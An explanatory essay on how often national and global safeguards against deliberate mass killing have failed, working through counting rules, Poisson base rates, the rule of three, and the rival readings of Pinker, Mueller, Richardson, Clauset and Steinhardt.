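# How often national and global control of catastrophic misuse has broken down: the historical record and what it implies

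## What counts as a breakdown of control, and how a rate is measured

Societies rely on police, constitutions, treaties, alliances and deterrence to stop people and governments from killing on a mass scale. A breakdown of control is an event in which institutions meant to prevent deliberate mass killing, or to keep the means for it out of reach, fail to do so. Anyone who plans for the misuse of a dangerous technology has to assume some rate at which existing safeguards will fail. History is the obvious source for that rate, but the estimate depends heavily on which events one counts as breakdowns.

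A planner can learn very little about either kind of failure from a single tally that combines plots the institutions missed with takeovers of the institutions themselves. On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City. No police force had detected the plot, but the institutions survived and the courts later convicted him. On 30 January 1933, President Hindenburg used his constitutional power to appoint Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany. Within twelve years, Hitler's government had started a war across Europe and murdered about six million Jews, and police who should have protected the victims had helped to round them up.

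### Levels and stages

Both cases are national breakdowns, in which a state's own institutions fail to stop a destructive person or group, including one that takes over the state. In a global breakdown, the community of states fails to stop a destructive state, a general war or a banned weapons programme. A national breakdown can lead to a global one, as Germany's did between 1933 and 1939.

Within each level it matters how far the event got. An attempt is a serious effort to kill on a mass scale or to acquire the means. A breach happens when someone breaks a rule or gets past a safeguard, whether or not deaths follow. A government that secretly makes weapons it has promised to give up commits a breach on the first day, even if it never uses them. Mass harm means deaths above a stated number. For attacks by small groups, a simple product links the three:

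rate of mass harm = rate of attempts × share of attempts that get past the safeguards × share of those that kill above the threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that groups make two attempts a year, that one in ten gets past the safeguards, and that a quarter of those kill enough people to count as a catastrophe. Catastrophes then occur at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once in twenty years on average, and attempts are forty times as frequent. We can't tell from the rate of catastrophes alone whether good policing or clumsy attackers kept them rare, and the two explanations imply different risks if attackers become more skilled.

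The record is also more complete for some stages than for others. Police may keep a foiled plot secret, and governments hide their treaty violations, so counts of attempts and breaches are minimums. Very large death tolls are harder to hide. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each. They concede that many conflicts are missing, including every war between native peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived. But they think it implausible that historians of Europe, Asia or Africa overlooked a conflict with one or two million dead.

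### Counting rules

Only deliberate acts count. This excludes natural disasters and accidents, such as a laboratory leak or a mistaken nuclear launch, so the resulting rate is lower than the rate of all catastrophes. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt listed events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Six were famines and three were epidemics. The other two, the world wars, are the only deliberate killings on the list, and counting only them lowers the rate to about 0.4% a year. Famines are hard to classify because, as Steinhardt notes, bad government policy contributed to many of them. A famine counts if a government starved people on purpose but doesn't count if it only mismanaged the food supply, and historians often disagree about which happened.

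Every count also needs a death threshold. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research group that has tracked wars since 1946, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the highest number on record (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). A common definition of armed conflict, which Cirillo and Taleb quote, requires only 25 battle-related deaths. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts reached 1,000 such deaths within the year, and none reached ten million. The number of conflicts can therefore be at a record high even if great wars have become rare.

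Death tolls are uncertain, so it can be unclear which events exceed a threshold. Cirillo and Taleb give a range of 48 to 85 million for the Second World War. For the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, they give 8 to 36 million and warn that the usual figure of 13 million could be ten times too high, because part of the apparent fall in population may only reflect a shortage of tax collectors to count people. Steinhardt puts First World War deaths at 20 million, or 1.1% of humanity, just above his threshold. Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate is 15.4 million, or about 0.9% of the world population they use. With that estimate, only one war since 1500 exceeds Steinhardt's threshold, and his rate for wars halves.

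For killing inside a single country, the most useful definition comes from the Early Warning Project, a forecasting programme that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College. Its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as deliberate action by armed groups that kills at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in the same country within a year and targets them because they belong to a particular group. The killers may be government forces, rebels or militias. The 2025–26 edition, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, keeps that wording. The definition covers national breakdown well but not completely, because it leaves out attacks across a border and would also leave out a bomber who killed a thousand strangers at random.

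The last rule is that a war and the atrocities committed during it count as one event within any one rate. The Holocaust does not add another global breakdown to the Second World War, although it belongs in a separate count of governments that became mass killers. Steinhardt left genocides out of his data to avoid double counting, but his longer list of catastrophes still includes the Taiping rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine.

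The opposite error is to lump separate events together. Cirillo and Taleb point out that historians use labels such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War to group generations of fighting into what looks like one enormous conflict. Such labels are more common for the distant past, so they make earlier wars look larger than they were. One could cut any long conflict into pieces of at most 25 years, but Cirillo and Taleb admit there is no good reason to prefer 25 years to 17. The counting rules in the Early Warning Project's *Ongoing Mass Killing* treat campaigns against separate groups or in separate regions of one country as separate onsets, which a historian of wars might not do.

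### From a count to a rate

A base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which StatsDirect's software documentation, *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, describes as the time at risk. For global breakdowns, exposure is measured in years, because there is only one international system. For national breakdowns, the usual unit is the country-year, one country observed for one year. The Early Warning Project reports that about 1.4% of countries have a new mass killing in a given year, or about two of the 168 countries its model covers.

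Dividing by exposure treats all the years, or all the countries, as alike. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a future case to give a rate for it, and choosing one takes judgement. In the project's forecast for 2024–25, only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan had more than a one in ten chance of a new mass killing over the two years. The world average is far too low for Chad and presumably too high for most of the other 164 countries. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer events, so the rate is less certain.

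To get from a rate to a probability one needs a model of how events arrive. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate, written λ (lambda). The probability that nothing happens in T years is then e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718, and the probability of at least one event is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

At an average rate of two new mass killings a year worldwide, the chance of at least one somewhere in the next year is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, although the average country's risk is only 1.4%.

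Some evidence suggests that interstate wars start at a constant rate. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that the gaps between the starts of interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 were statistically indistinguishable from those a Poisson process would produce. This does not prove that the rate was constant, because a slow drift could go undetected in a dataset of this size.

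The world wars make a good worked example. From 1900 to the end of 2025 there were two in 126 years, so λ is 2/126, about 0.016, or 1.6% a year. Over 50 years λT comes to 0.79, and the chance of at least one world war is 1 − e^(−0.79), about 55%. (The 0.79 is the average number of wars to expect in 50 years. It is higher than the probability of having any, because some half-centuries would contain two or more.)

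Two events are very few, though, and the same underlying risk could easily have produced one or four by chance. The standard way to show this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value at least 95 times in 100 if the model holds. The table in McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives limits of 0.2422 and 7.2247 for an observed count of two. If the true average for the period were 0.2422, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more events, and if it were 7.2247, only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. Dividing the limits by 126 years gives roughly 0.2% and 5.7% a year, so the upper limit is about 30 times the lower. Over 50 years, the chance of a world war ranges from 9% to 94%, and the 55% figure should always be given with this range.

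That interval accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that there were two events and that 1900 was the right year to start. Cirillo and Taleb accept that most of the causes of the Second World War lay in the First, which makes it harder to treat the two as independent, and a historian could reasonably count 1914 to 1945 as one breakdown with a pause in it. The starting year matters even more. People choose 1900 knowing that two world wars follow soon after, and a count that starts in 1500 spreads the same two wars over 526 years. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses a much longer record and gives an average wait of 136 years for a conflict with at least ten million casualties, which falls between the averages from those two starting years. Scaling past death tolls up to today's population shortens the wait to 52 years.

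| Events counted | Record | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wars, as two events | 2 in 1900–2025 | 1.6% | 55% |
| World wars, as one event | 1 in 1900–2025 | 0.8% | 33% |
| Wars that killed 1% of humanity within a decade (Steinhardt) | 2 in 1500–2025 | 0.4% | 17% |
| The same, with famines and epidemics (Steinhardt) | 11 in 1500–2025 | 2.1% | 65% |
| Conflicts with at least 10 million casualties, unscaled (Taleb) | average wait of 136 years | 0.7% | 31% |

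All the rates for war in the table fall within the interval of 0.2% to 5.7%. They differ only because they are based on different definitions.

### When the count is zero

For the worst outcomes, the record often contains no cases. The observed rate is then zero, but this does not show that the true rate is zero. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended that they use a rule of thumb published by the statistician James Hanley in 1983. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/n.

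If the risk per trial is r, the probability of n trials without an event is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives a value very close to 3/n when n is above 30, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. (McMaster University's table gives 3.69 for zero events because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

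Applied to years instead of patients, the rule gives an upper bound on the yearly rate of events that have never happened. In the 526 years since 1500, no war in Steinhardt's table has killed 10% of humanity within a decade. The upper bound is therefore 3/526, or about 0.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of such a war in the next 50 years would be 25%. Shorter runs give looser bounds, and the 80 years without a world war since 1945 are consistent with a rate of nearly 4% a year.

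Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the ceiling as the expected rate, out of caution, can backfire when the number feeds into further predictions or decisions. A planner who did this for several dangers would give the most weight to the one with the shortest record, because it has the highest ceiling. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from an honest prior estimate that uses whatever else is known, then updating it on the record of zero events. The result may then depend mostly on the prior, and people with different priors will get different rates.

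### Four readings of the record

The most hopeful view is that control has grown stronger, so past rates are too high for today. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, describes the psychologist Steven Pinker and the political scientist John Mueller as the best-known defenders of the claim that violence has declined. A second view, close to Cirillo and Taleb's, is that large failures recur at a steady rate and their death tolls are heavy-tailed, with a few giant events causing most of the deaths, so several quiet decades are almost no evidence that the risk has fallen. A third view is that past rates are too low, because new technology puts mass killing within reach of people who could not have managed it before. A fourth is that history gives no usable rate, because the cases are few, the choice of reference class is subjective, and nobody would have survived the very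 worst outcomes to record them.

The first two views disagree about whether λ has fallen since 1945. A longer record could in principle settle that, but the choice of data matters. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) compares Pinker's claim with Uppsala's finding that conflicts between states rose to eight in 2025, the most since 1946. That finding counts against a general claim that wars are becoming rarer, but it is weak evidence about the rate of the largest wars, because most of the eight conflicts were far smaller than a world war.

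Defenders of the third view can accept any answer about 1945 and still object that the next attacker will have tools the previous ones lacked. Steinhardt disagrees with the general form of this argument because many technologies have appeared over the centuries and none has by itself caused a catastrophe on the scale he considers. He makes exceptions for technologies that share features with past causes of mass death, such as engineered pathogens, which can copy themselves as natural epidemics do. Attempts are better evidence on this question than death tolls, since they show what held earlier attackers back and whether a new tool would remove that obstacle. The fourth view is a more basic objection, because even the wide interval of 0.2% to 5.7% assumes that the next world war would come from the same process as the last two.

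## The view that control has grown stronger

Steven Pinker set out the hopeful view in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argues that death rates from violence have fallen over the centuries because governments, trade and changing norms have given people fewer reasons to kill. He doesn't claim that people have become gentler by nature.

### States, trade and norms

A government that punishes attackers removes much of the gain from attacking. People who can rely on the police also have less need to strike first or take revenge. In *A History of Violence* (2011), a lecture that previewed the book, Pinker compared societies with and without this protection. In 20 archaeological samples from societies without a state, violence caused about 15% of deaths on average. Worldwide in the twentieth century, it caused about 3%, even counting genocides and man-made famines. The risk of murder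 in England has fallen about fifty-fold since the Middle Ages. Pinker adds that violence tends to return where the state is weak or absent, as in failed states and collapsed empires.

No police force has authority over states, so peace between them needs another explanation. Pinker argues that trade makes foreigners more valuable alive than dead, that literacy and travel spread norms against cruelty, and that international organisations settle disputes and send peacekeepers. He cites the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal, who found that democracy, trade and international organisations each predicted peace after controlling for other factors.

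War deaths have fallen steeply since 1945. In *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, Pinker (2013) put the yearly death rate from war at almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since Korea, although statisticians disagree about whether chance alone could explain such a long run.

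In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker suggests that the killing before this peace was partly bad luck. He argues that three exceptionally bloodthirsty men, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, happened to take over powerful states and caused most of the twentieth century's deaths from war and genocide. This fits poorly with the rest of his case, because if luck in who held power can explain the worst decades, it can also explain some of the peaceful ones.

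His account implies that breakdowns should become rarer in states that are strong, democratic and open to trade, and should cluster elsewhere. He is more cautious about the future than his critics often assume. He expects no return of war between developed countries any time soon, but he calls terrorist attacks, civil wars and wars involving non-democracies "too capricious to predict". These are among the failures whose frequency planners most need to know.

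Events since 2011 have given Pinker's thesis mixed support. He told a Harvard audience in 2015 that the decline in violence had reversed in only one area, the number of civil wars (Harvard Gazette, 2015). When Spencer (2024) returned to the thesis in *Are the better angels really winning?*, he could point to wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan and to coups in West Africa. Uppsala has also recorded a recent rise in conflicts between states, which contradicts Pinker's 2013 description of such wars as extremely rare. His narrower claim about great powers and the richest countries still holds.

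### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

John Mueller is just as hopeful, for different reasons. In a summary of his book *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2012) argues that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history, that most states without them have had little desire for them, and that terrorists cannot get them. He credits leaders' caution for the absence of nuclear war. He compares a crisis to a ladder, because leaders grow more frightened with each rung and look for a way down. People more often picture an escalator, on which one false step carries everyone up to all-out war. Pinker agrees with Mueller, and says that documents from the Cuban missile crisis show both governments making larger concessions than they had to.

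Mueller argues that technical difficulty makes terrorists unlikely to get a nuclear bomb. Stigler (2011), reviewing *Atomic Obsession* for the US Naval War College, summarised the obstacles. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, is very hard to steal. Building the bomb would take complex experiments beyond the means of a small group, and a stolen weapon may contain safeguards that wreck it if the thieves do not follow the exact procedure. Mueller calls the likelihood that terrorists will get a bomb "vanishingly small", but the Belfer Center, a security research centre at Harvard, disputes this.

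Neither Mueller nor Pinker gives much credit to nuclear deterrence. Pinker argues that the Second World War had already shown how ruinous a conventional war would be. He adds that nuclear threats are so far out of proportion to most disputes that other countries treat them as bluffs.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to a norm. She argues that after Hiroshima people came to see the weapons as unacceptable, and that American leaders either shared this feeling or feared a political backlash if they defied it. Deterrence cannot easily explain why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, since North Vietnam had none (although its Soviet and Chinese allies did). On her account, non-use should become more secure as the norm strengthens. But a norm can also fail suddenly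 if one government breaks it and faces few consequences.

Pinker infers from the long record of non-use that the chance of nuclear use is "probably very small". The record alone can't support this, because by the rule of three, even 81 years without nuclear use since Nagasaki are consistent with a risk of up to 3.7% a year. A much lower estimate has to rest on the caution, technical obstacles or taboo that these authors describe.

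### Forecasts that did not come true

Mueller's other evidence is a long list of failed warnings. President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not.

The most detailed test is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 security specialists and received 85 replies. He warned readers that this was not a scientific poll. The specialists gave separate probabilities for four kinds of attack within five years:

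| Attack | Median answer | Average answer | Did it happen by mid-2010? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion, by anyone | 10% | 16.4% | No |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 19.7% | No |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 20.1% | Probably not |
| Dirty bomb affecting "a major portion of a city" | 25% | 27.1% | No |

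People usually remember the survey for a combined risk of 50%, but Lugar never asked respondents for a combined figure. He wrote in his summary that the answers suggested the "combined risk of a WMD attack over five years is as high as 50%", where WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction. He did not show how he reached that figure, and he warned against simply compounding the four answers, because the risks are not independent. Yet compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75), or 48%. If the four risks tend to rise and fall together, the combined risk is lower, and could be as low as the 25% for a dirty bomb alone. Others soon dropped Lugar's hedge. CBS News reported 50% as the experts' conclusion, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes it as their estimate.

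The chemical question is the hardest to settle. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents in Iraq added chlorine tanks to truck bombs. The gas sickened hundreds of people, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. The forecast came true only if any deadly attack involving a chemical counts, even when the chemical itself doesn't kill many people. It is also unclear whether the August 2013 sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, counts toward Lugar's ten-year figure, a combined risk of up to 70%. The attack killed hundreds of people, and Western governments blamed Syrian government forces. It fits the phrase "WMD attack" in Lugar's summary, but his chemical question covered only terrorists.

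Michael Krepon, one of the 85 respondents, revisited the estimates in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. He joked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for them to hold up. He explained the pessimism by quoting the political scientist Richard Betts, who said that the people interested in the question are those inclined to worry about it. For this reason, Lugar's choice of specialists may well have raised the estimates.

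Even so, the lack of attacks is weak evidence that the experts were wrong. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%. At that rate, the chance of no attack in two decades would be 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

Their forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons were much less accurate. The median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only three of the 63 people who gave a twenty-year forecast expected fewer than two. By 2025 there had been at most one, North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. Almost all of these specialists therefore overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, which supports Mueller's complaint much better than the quiet years do.

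A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Lugar wanted more money for the programme he had founded with Senator Sam Nunn to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By his account it had helped to destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads and to remove every nuclear weapon from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If such work kept terrorists from getting a bomb, then control did grow stronger, and neglecting it would bring the danger back. If Mueller is right that terrorists could not have built one anyway, the danger was always small and the safeguards added little. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a largely favourable assessment from a reader concerned with global catastrophes, leans towards Mueller on the spread of weapons to states. It credits the weapons' high cost and low usefulness with limiting that spread at least as much as efforts to prevent it. A long lapse in safeguards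 somewhere would lead to more attacks only if the first explanation is right.

### Hanson's doubts about growing vulnerability

The economist Robin Hanson defends part of the hopeful view without claiming that institutions have improved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that some future technology might make mass destruction too easy for ordinary policing to prevent. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that many people in technology go further and say that guns, germs, hacking and other tools are already letting small groups do more and more damage. He had not yet seen anyone produce a data series showing such a trend.

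In support, Hanson added to the post a 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also added work by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

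Cost per death is a good measure of what an attacker must spend to build a weapon but, as a reader pointed out beneath the post, it works poorly if he can steal one. The lack of a trend so far is evidence only about the tools that small groups have had.

Hanson also fears that planning around very unlikely disasters will lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Extreme scenarios can be used to argue for more government power or for less, and he sees no easy way to weigh them against each other. This matters here because a strong state, Pinker's main remedy for violence, can itself kill people.

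### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Everyday violence and mass killing can move in opposite directions. GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* (2015), a post on the charity evaluator's blog, tested this with the list of the 100 deadliest atrocities that Pinker drew on. The table compares worldwide deaths from those events with estimates of murder in Europe, both per 100,000 people per year.

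| Century | Deaths from the worst atrocities | Deadliest event, with its share of those deaths | Murders in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 98.0 | Genghis Khan's conquests, 90% | 32 |
| 14th | 54.7 | Timur's conquests, 56% | 32 |
| 15th | 20.8 | Timur's conquests, 29% | 41 |
| 16th | 30.4 | Atlantic slave trade, 30% | 19 |
| 17th | 104.9 | Fall of the Ming dynasty, 48% | – |
| 18th | 33.3 | Famines in British India, 34% | 3.2 |
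| 19th | 44.6 | Taiping rebellion, 36% | – |
| 20th | 81.1 | Second World War, 33% | – |

Murder fell more than tenfold between the fifteenth century and the eighteenth. Deaths from atrocities show no clear trend from the thirteenth century to the twentieth, and how bad a century looks depends on one or two events. The older death tolls are very uncertain, so the ranking of centuries could easily change. GiveWell still thinks that total violence has probably fallen and that Pinker's larger point stands. But it also suggests that the growing power of governments helped to suppress murder and may have made the largest atrocities worse. If so, stronger governments would make small failures of policing rarer but a national breakdown deadlier.

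A good record against small attacks is therefore weak evidence about large ones. Suppose a war that kills 1% of humanity happens once a century on average. That averages 10 deaths per 100,000 people per year, more than the worldwide murder rate of 6.2 that GiveWell quotes. Police could halve the murder rate, and people could live through decades of real improvement, while the larger risk, from war, stayed the same.

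Pinker accepts that one group with a stray nuclear weapon "could send the statistics skyward". He calls it almost a philosophical question whether this would refute him, since perhaps nobody else would approve of the violence. This is a fair defence of a claim about how most people behave, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often control fails.

A war between great powers would be the clearest evidence against the hopeful view, but other signs could appear sooner. New mass killings in stable, democratic, trading countries would count against Pinker's mechanisms, but more of them in failed states would not. Mueller's case would be weaker if investigators found a terrorist group with enough fissile material and a workable bomb design, even if police stopped it in time. Tannenwald's would be weaker if a government used a nuclear weapon and other countries kept dealing with that government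 much as before. Hanson has named his own test, which is data showing a steady rise in the harm done by small groups.

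## The view that large failures recur at a steady rate

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who pioneered the statistical study of war, found that wars start much as accidents do, at random and with no long-term trend in their frequency. He also found that a few very large wars cause most of the deaths. On this view, chance alone will sometimes produce quiet decades like those that encourage Pinker and Mueller, so planners should expect large failures about as often as in the past.

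### When wars start

Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, used a list compiled by the American scholar Quincy Wright. It has 299 outbreaks of war in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931, or 0.69 a year. If wars arrive by a Poisson process, the probability of exactly n outbreaks in a year is e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For n = 0 and λ = 0.69 this comes to 50%, so about 216 of the 432 years should have passed without a new war. In fact 223 did, and the other years fit about as well:

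| New wars in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years predicted | 216 | 150 | 52 | 12 | 2 |
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 |

Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about three times in ten. Wars can still have causes despite this match. Richardson compared them to marriages, which follow statistical patterns even though a biographer can explain why a particular couple married.

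Events that occur at a constant average rate are not evenly spaced. If a world war starts once a century on average, any given 80-year period has a 45% chance (e^(−0.8)) of containing none. After one world war starts, the chance of another starting within 25 years, the gap between 1914 and 1939, is 22% (1 − e^(−0.25)). So neither a long peace nor two world wars in one generation is strong evidence that the rate has changed. In simulations for *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset kept the real starting dates and drew each war's size at random from the historical sizes. About 11% of the simulated histories contained a period with as many large wars as 1914 to 1939, and most contained one as quiet as the decades that followed.

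Richardson's own results also show that the rate of outbreaks varied over periods of decades. He counted 143 outbreaks in the first half of his period and 156 in the second, so there was no sign of long-term drift. But when he divided the record into eight blocks of 54 years, the number of outbreaks ranged from 16 (in 1716–1769) to 54 (in 1824–1877). A Poisson process with an average of 37 per block would produce this much variation less than once in a thousand times, and Richardson rejected the constant rate at this scale. He had counted a few very large wars as several wars each, including the First World War as five, but none of them took place between 1824 and 1877, so this can't explain the high count in that block.

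This is awkward for planners, because most plans extend no further than about 54 years. The long-run average is still a sensible starting point, but the rate in any one half-century could easily be 50% below or above it. Clauset's data cover 181 years, which is too short a period to show such swings well.

### Why the largest war dominates the total

Richardson wanted to compare murders and world wars on one scale, so he borrowed the idea of magnitude from astronomy. A quarrel that kills 100 people has magnitude 2, and one that kills a million has magnitude 6. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002) describes his list, which runs from about 1820 to 1950 and includes 315 conflicts that each killed about 300 people or more. By his count, the two world wars killed about 36 million people, or about 60% of all deaths from deliberate violence in the period, including murders.

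A power law describes sizes of this kind. The probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α), where α (alpha) is a constant that sets how quickly large events become rare. The law usually holds only above some minimum size, m. For the probabilities to add up to 1, the full formula has to be (α − 1) × m^(α−1) × x^(−α). Integrating this from x upwards gives the share of events that are at least as large as x:

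share of events of size x or more = (x/m)^(−(α−1))

Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for the 51 interstate wars since 1823 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Smaller wars did not fit the same curve. If we round α to 1.5, the share of these wars with at least x deaths is 1 divided by the square root of x/m, so one in ten would be at least 100 times the minimum size.

Of ten wars that each killed at least 10,000 people, one should reach 100 times that minimum, so the largest will typically kill about a million. Two should reach 25 times the minimum, so the second largest will typically kill about 250,000. The third kills about 111,000, the fourth 62,500, and so on down to 10,000 for the smallest. Together the ten wars kill about 1.55 million people, and the largest accounts for 65% of the deaths. If the sizes were spread evenly between 10,000 and 20,000, the largest would account for only 13%.

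Someone who lived through the other nine wars but not the largest would put the average war at 61,000 deaths, when the true average for the ten is 155,000. A record without a giant war therefore tends to understate the danger. When α is below 2, the average never settles down, because a longer record will usually contain a new largest war that pulls it up again. (A real war can't kill more people than exist, so the power law must fail at some size.)

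Clauset uses human height as a comparison. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see very long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants did not exist.

*Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) also supports the heavy tail, having found a power law in war deaths over a much longer period. Even Pinker accepts the heavy tail, describing extreme values as "extremely unlikely but not astronomically unlikely" in a passage that the *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes. So he and the defenders of a steady rate agree about the spread of war sizes in the past, but disagree about whether large wars have since become less likely.

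### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

Steinhardt counted catastrophes of every kind, not only violence as Richardson had, so his data can show what share of them was deliberate. He wrote a script that collected Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, then divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters.

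Seventeen of them killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade, and these make up his strict list. Steinhardt describes them as five wars, eight famines and four epidemics, but the table beneath lists four wars and five epidemics. The published version, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, repeats the counts in his description. The four wars in the table are the First and Second World Wars, the An Lushan rebellion and the wars in which the state of Qin unified China in the third century BC.

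Eleven of the 17 events have happened since 1500, which gives the rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt found that, among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, the probability of a given death rate was roughly inversely proportional to that rate. He extrapolated that events that kill 10% should be a tenth as common as those that kill 1%, or about 0.2% a year, which adds up to about 5% over 25 years.

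This 5% is a poor guide to deliberate killing. The only two events on the strict list that killed 10% of humanity were natural epidemics, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. The deadliest war on the list, the An Lushan rebellion, killed 4.6%, and the death toll behind that figure is in doubt.

The two world wars, the only clearly deliberate events on the list since 1500, give a rate of 2/526, or 0.38% a year, and a 9% chance of at least one such war in 25 years. If wars follow the same 1/r pattern as the whole list, where r is the death rate, a war that kills 10% of humanity has a rate of 0.038% a year and a chance of about 1% over 25 years, a fifth of Steinhardt's figure. Two wars are too few to show whether wars follow that pattern.

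The ten-year limit excludes most of the deadliest wars. Steinhardt's earlier tables include three slower wars since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity: the fall of the Ming dynasty (4.7%), the Taiping rebellion (2.2%) and the Thirty Years' War (1.1%). Including them more than doubles the rate, although hunger and disease caused many of the deaths.

| Wars that killed at least 1% of humanity | Number | Rate per year, with 95% interval | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
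|---|---|---|---|
| Under ten years long, 1500–2025 | 2 | 0.38% (0.05% to 1.4%) | 9% |
| Any length, 1500–2025 | 5 | 0.95% (0.3% to 2.2%) | 21% |
| Under ten years long, 230 BC–2025 | 4 | 0.18% (0.05% to 0.45%) | 4% |

Counting famines could raise these rates further. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 killed 29 million people, or 0.98% of humanity, by Steinhardt's figures, so it just misses the strict list. Mao's policies caused much of it, but historians dispute the extent to which his government knowingly starved people.

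Clauset's model gives a similar rate using a different method. It estimates a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about 0.6% a year. The two estimates give each other only limited support, because both depend heavily on the same two world wars.

### Gaps in the older record

Steinhardt's longer list has many more catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 than in earlier periods. He suspects that this is because historians recorded more of what happened, rather than because the rate rose. He thinks so mainly because recorded famines increase along with everything else, even though better farming and transport should have made famines rarer.

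He also tested whether the rate was steady before the increase. He counted the catastrophes in each decade from 1500 to 1900 and applied two standard tests, one for correlation between nearby decades and one for runs of high or low counts. Neither test rejected the hypothesis that every decade had the same underlying rate (p = 0.36 and p = 0.26). This is only mild support for a steady rate, because those four centuries had at most about 30 events, and with so few the tests could easily miss a moderate change.

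Reporting bias could also hide a decline, which Steinhardt doesn't discuss. If historians missed more events in the sixteenth century than in the nineteenth, a steady count means that the true rate was falling, as Pinker would expect. The bias should be weaker for the largest wars, but smaller events do seem to be missing. If the 1/r pattern continued below 1%, fast events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity would occur about 0.2 times a year, but Steinhardt finds only 0.08. He suggests underreporting as one explanation, though the true rate may also stop following the 1/r pattern at that point.

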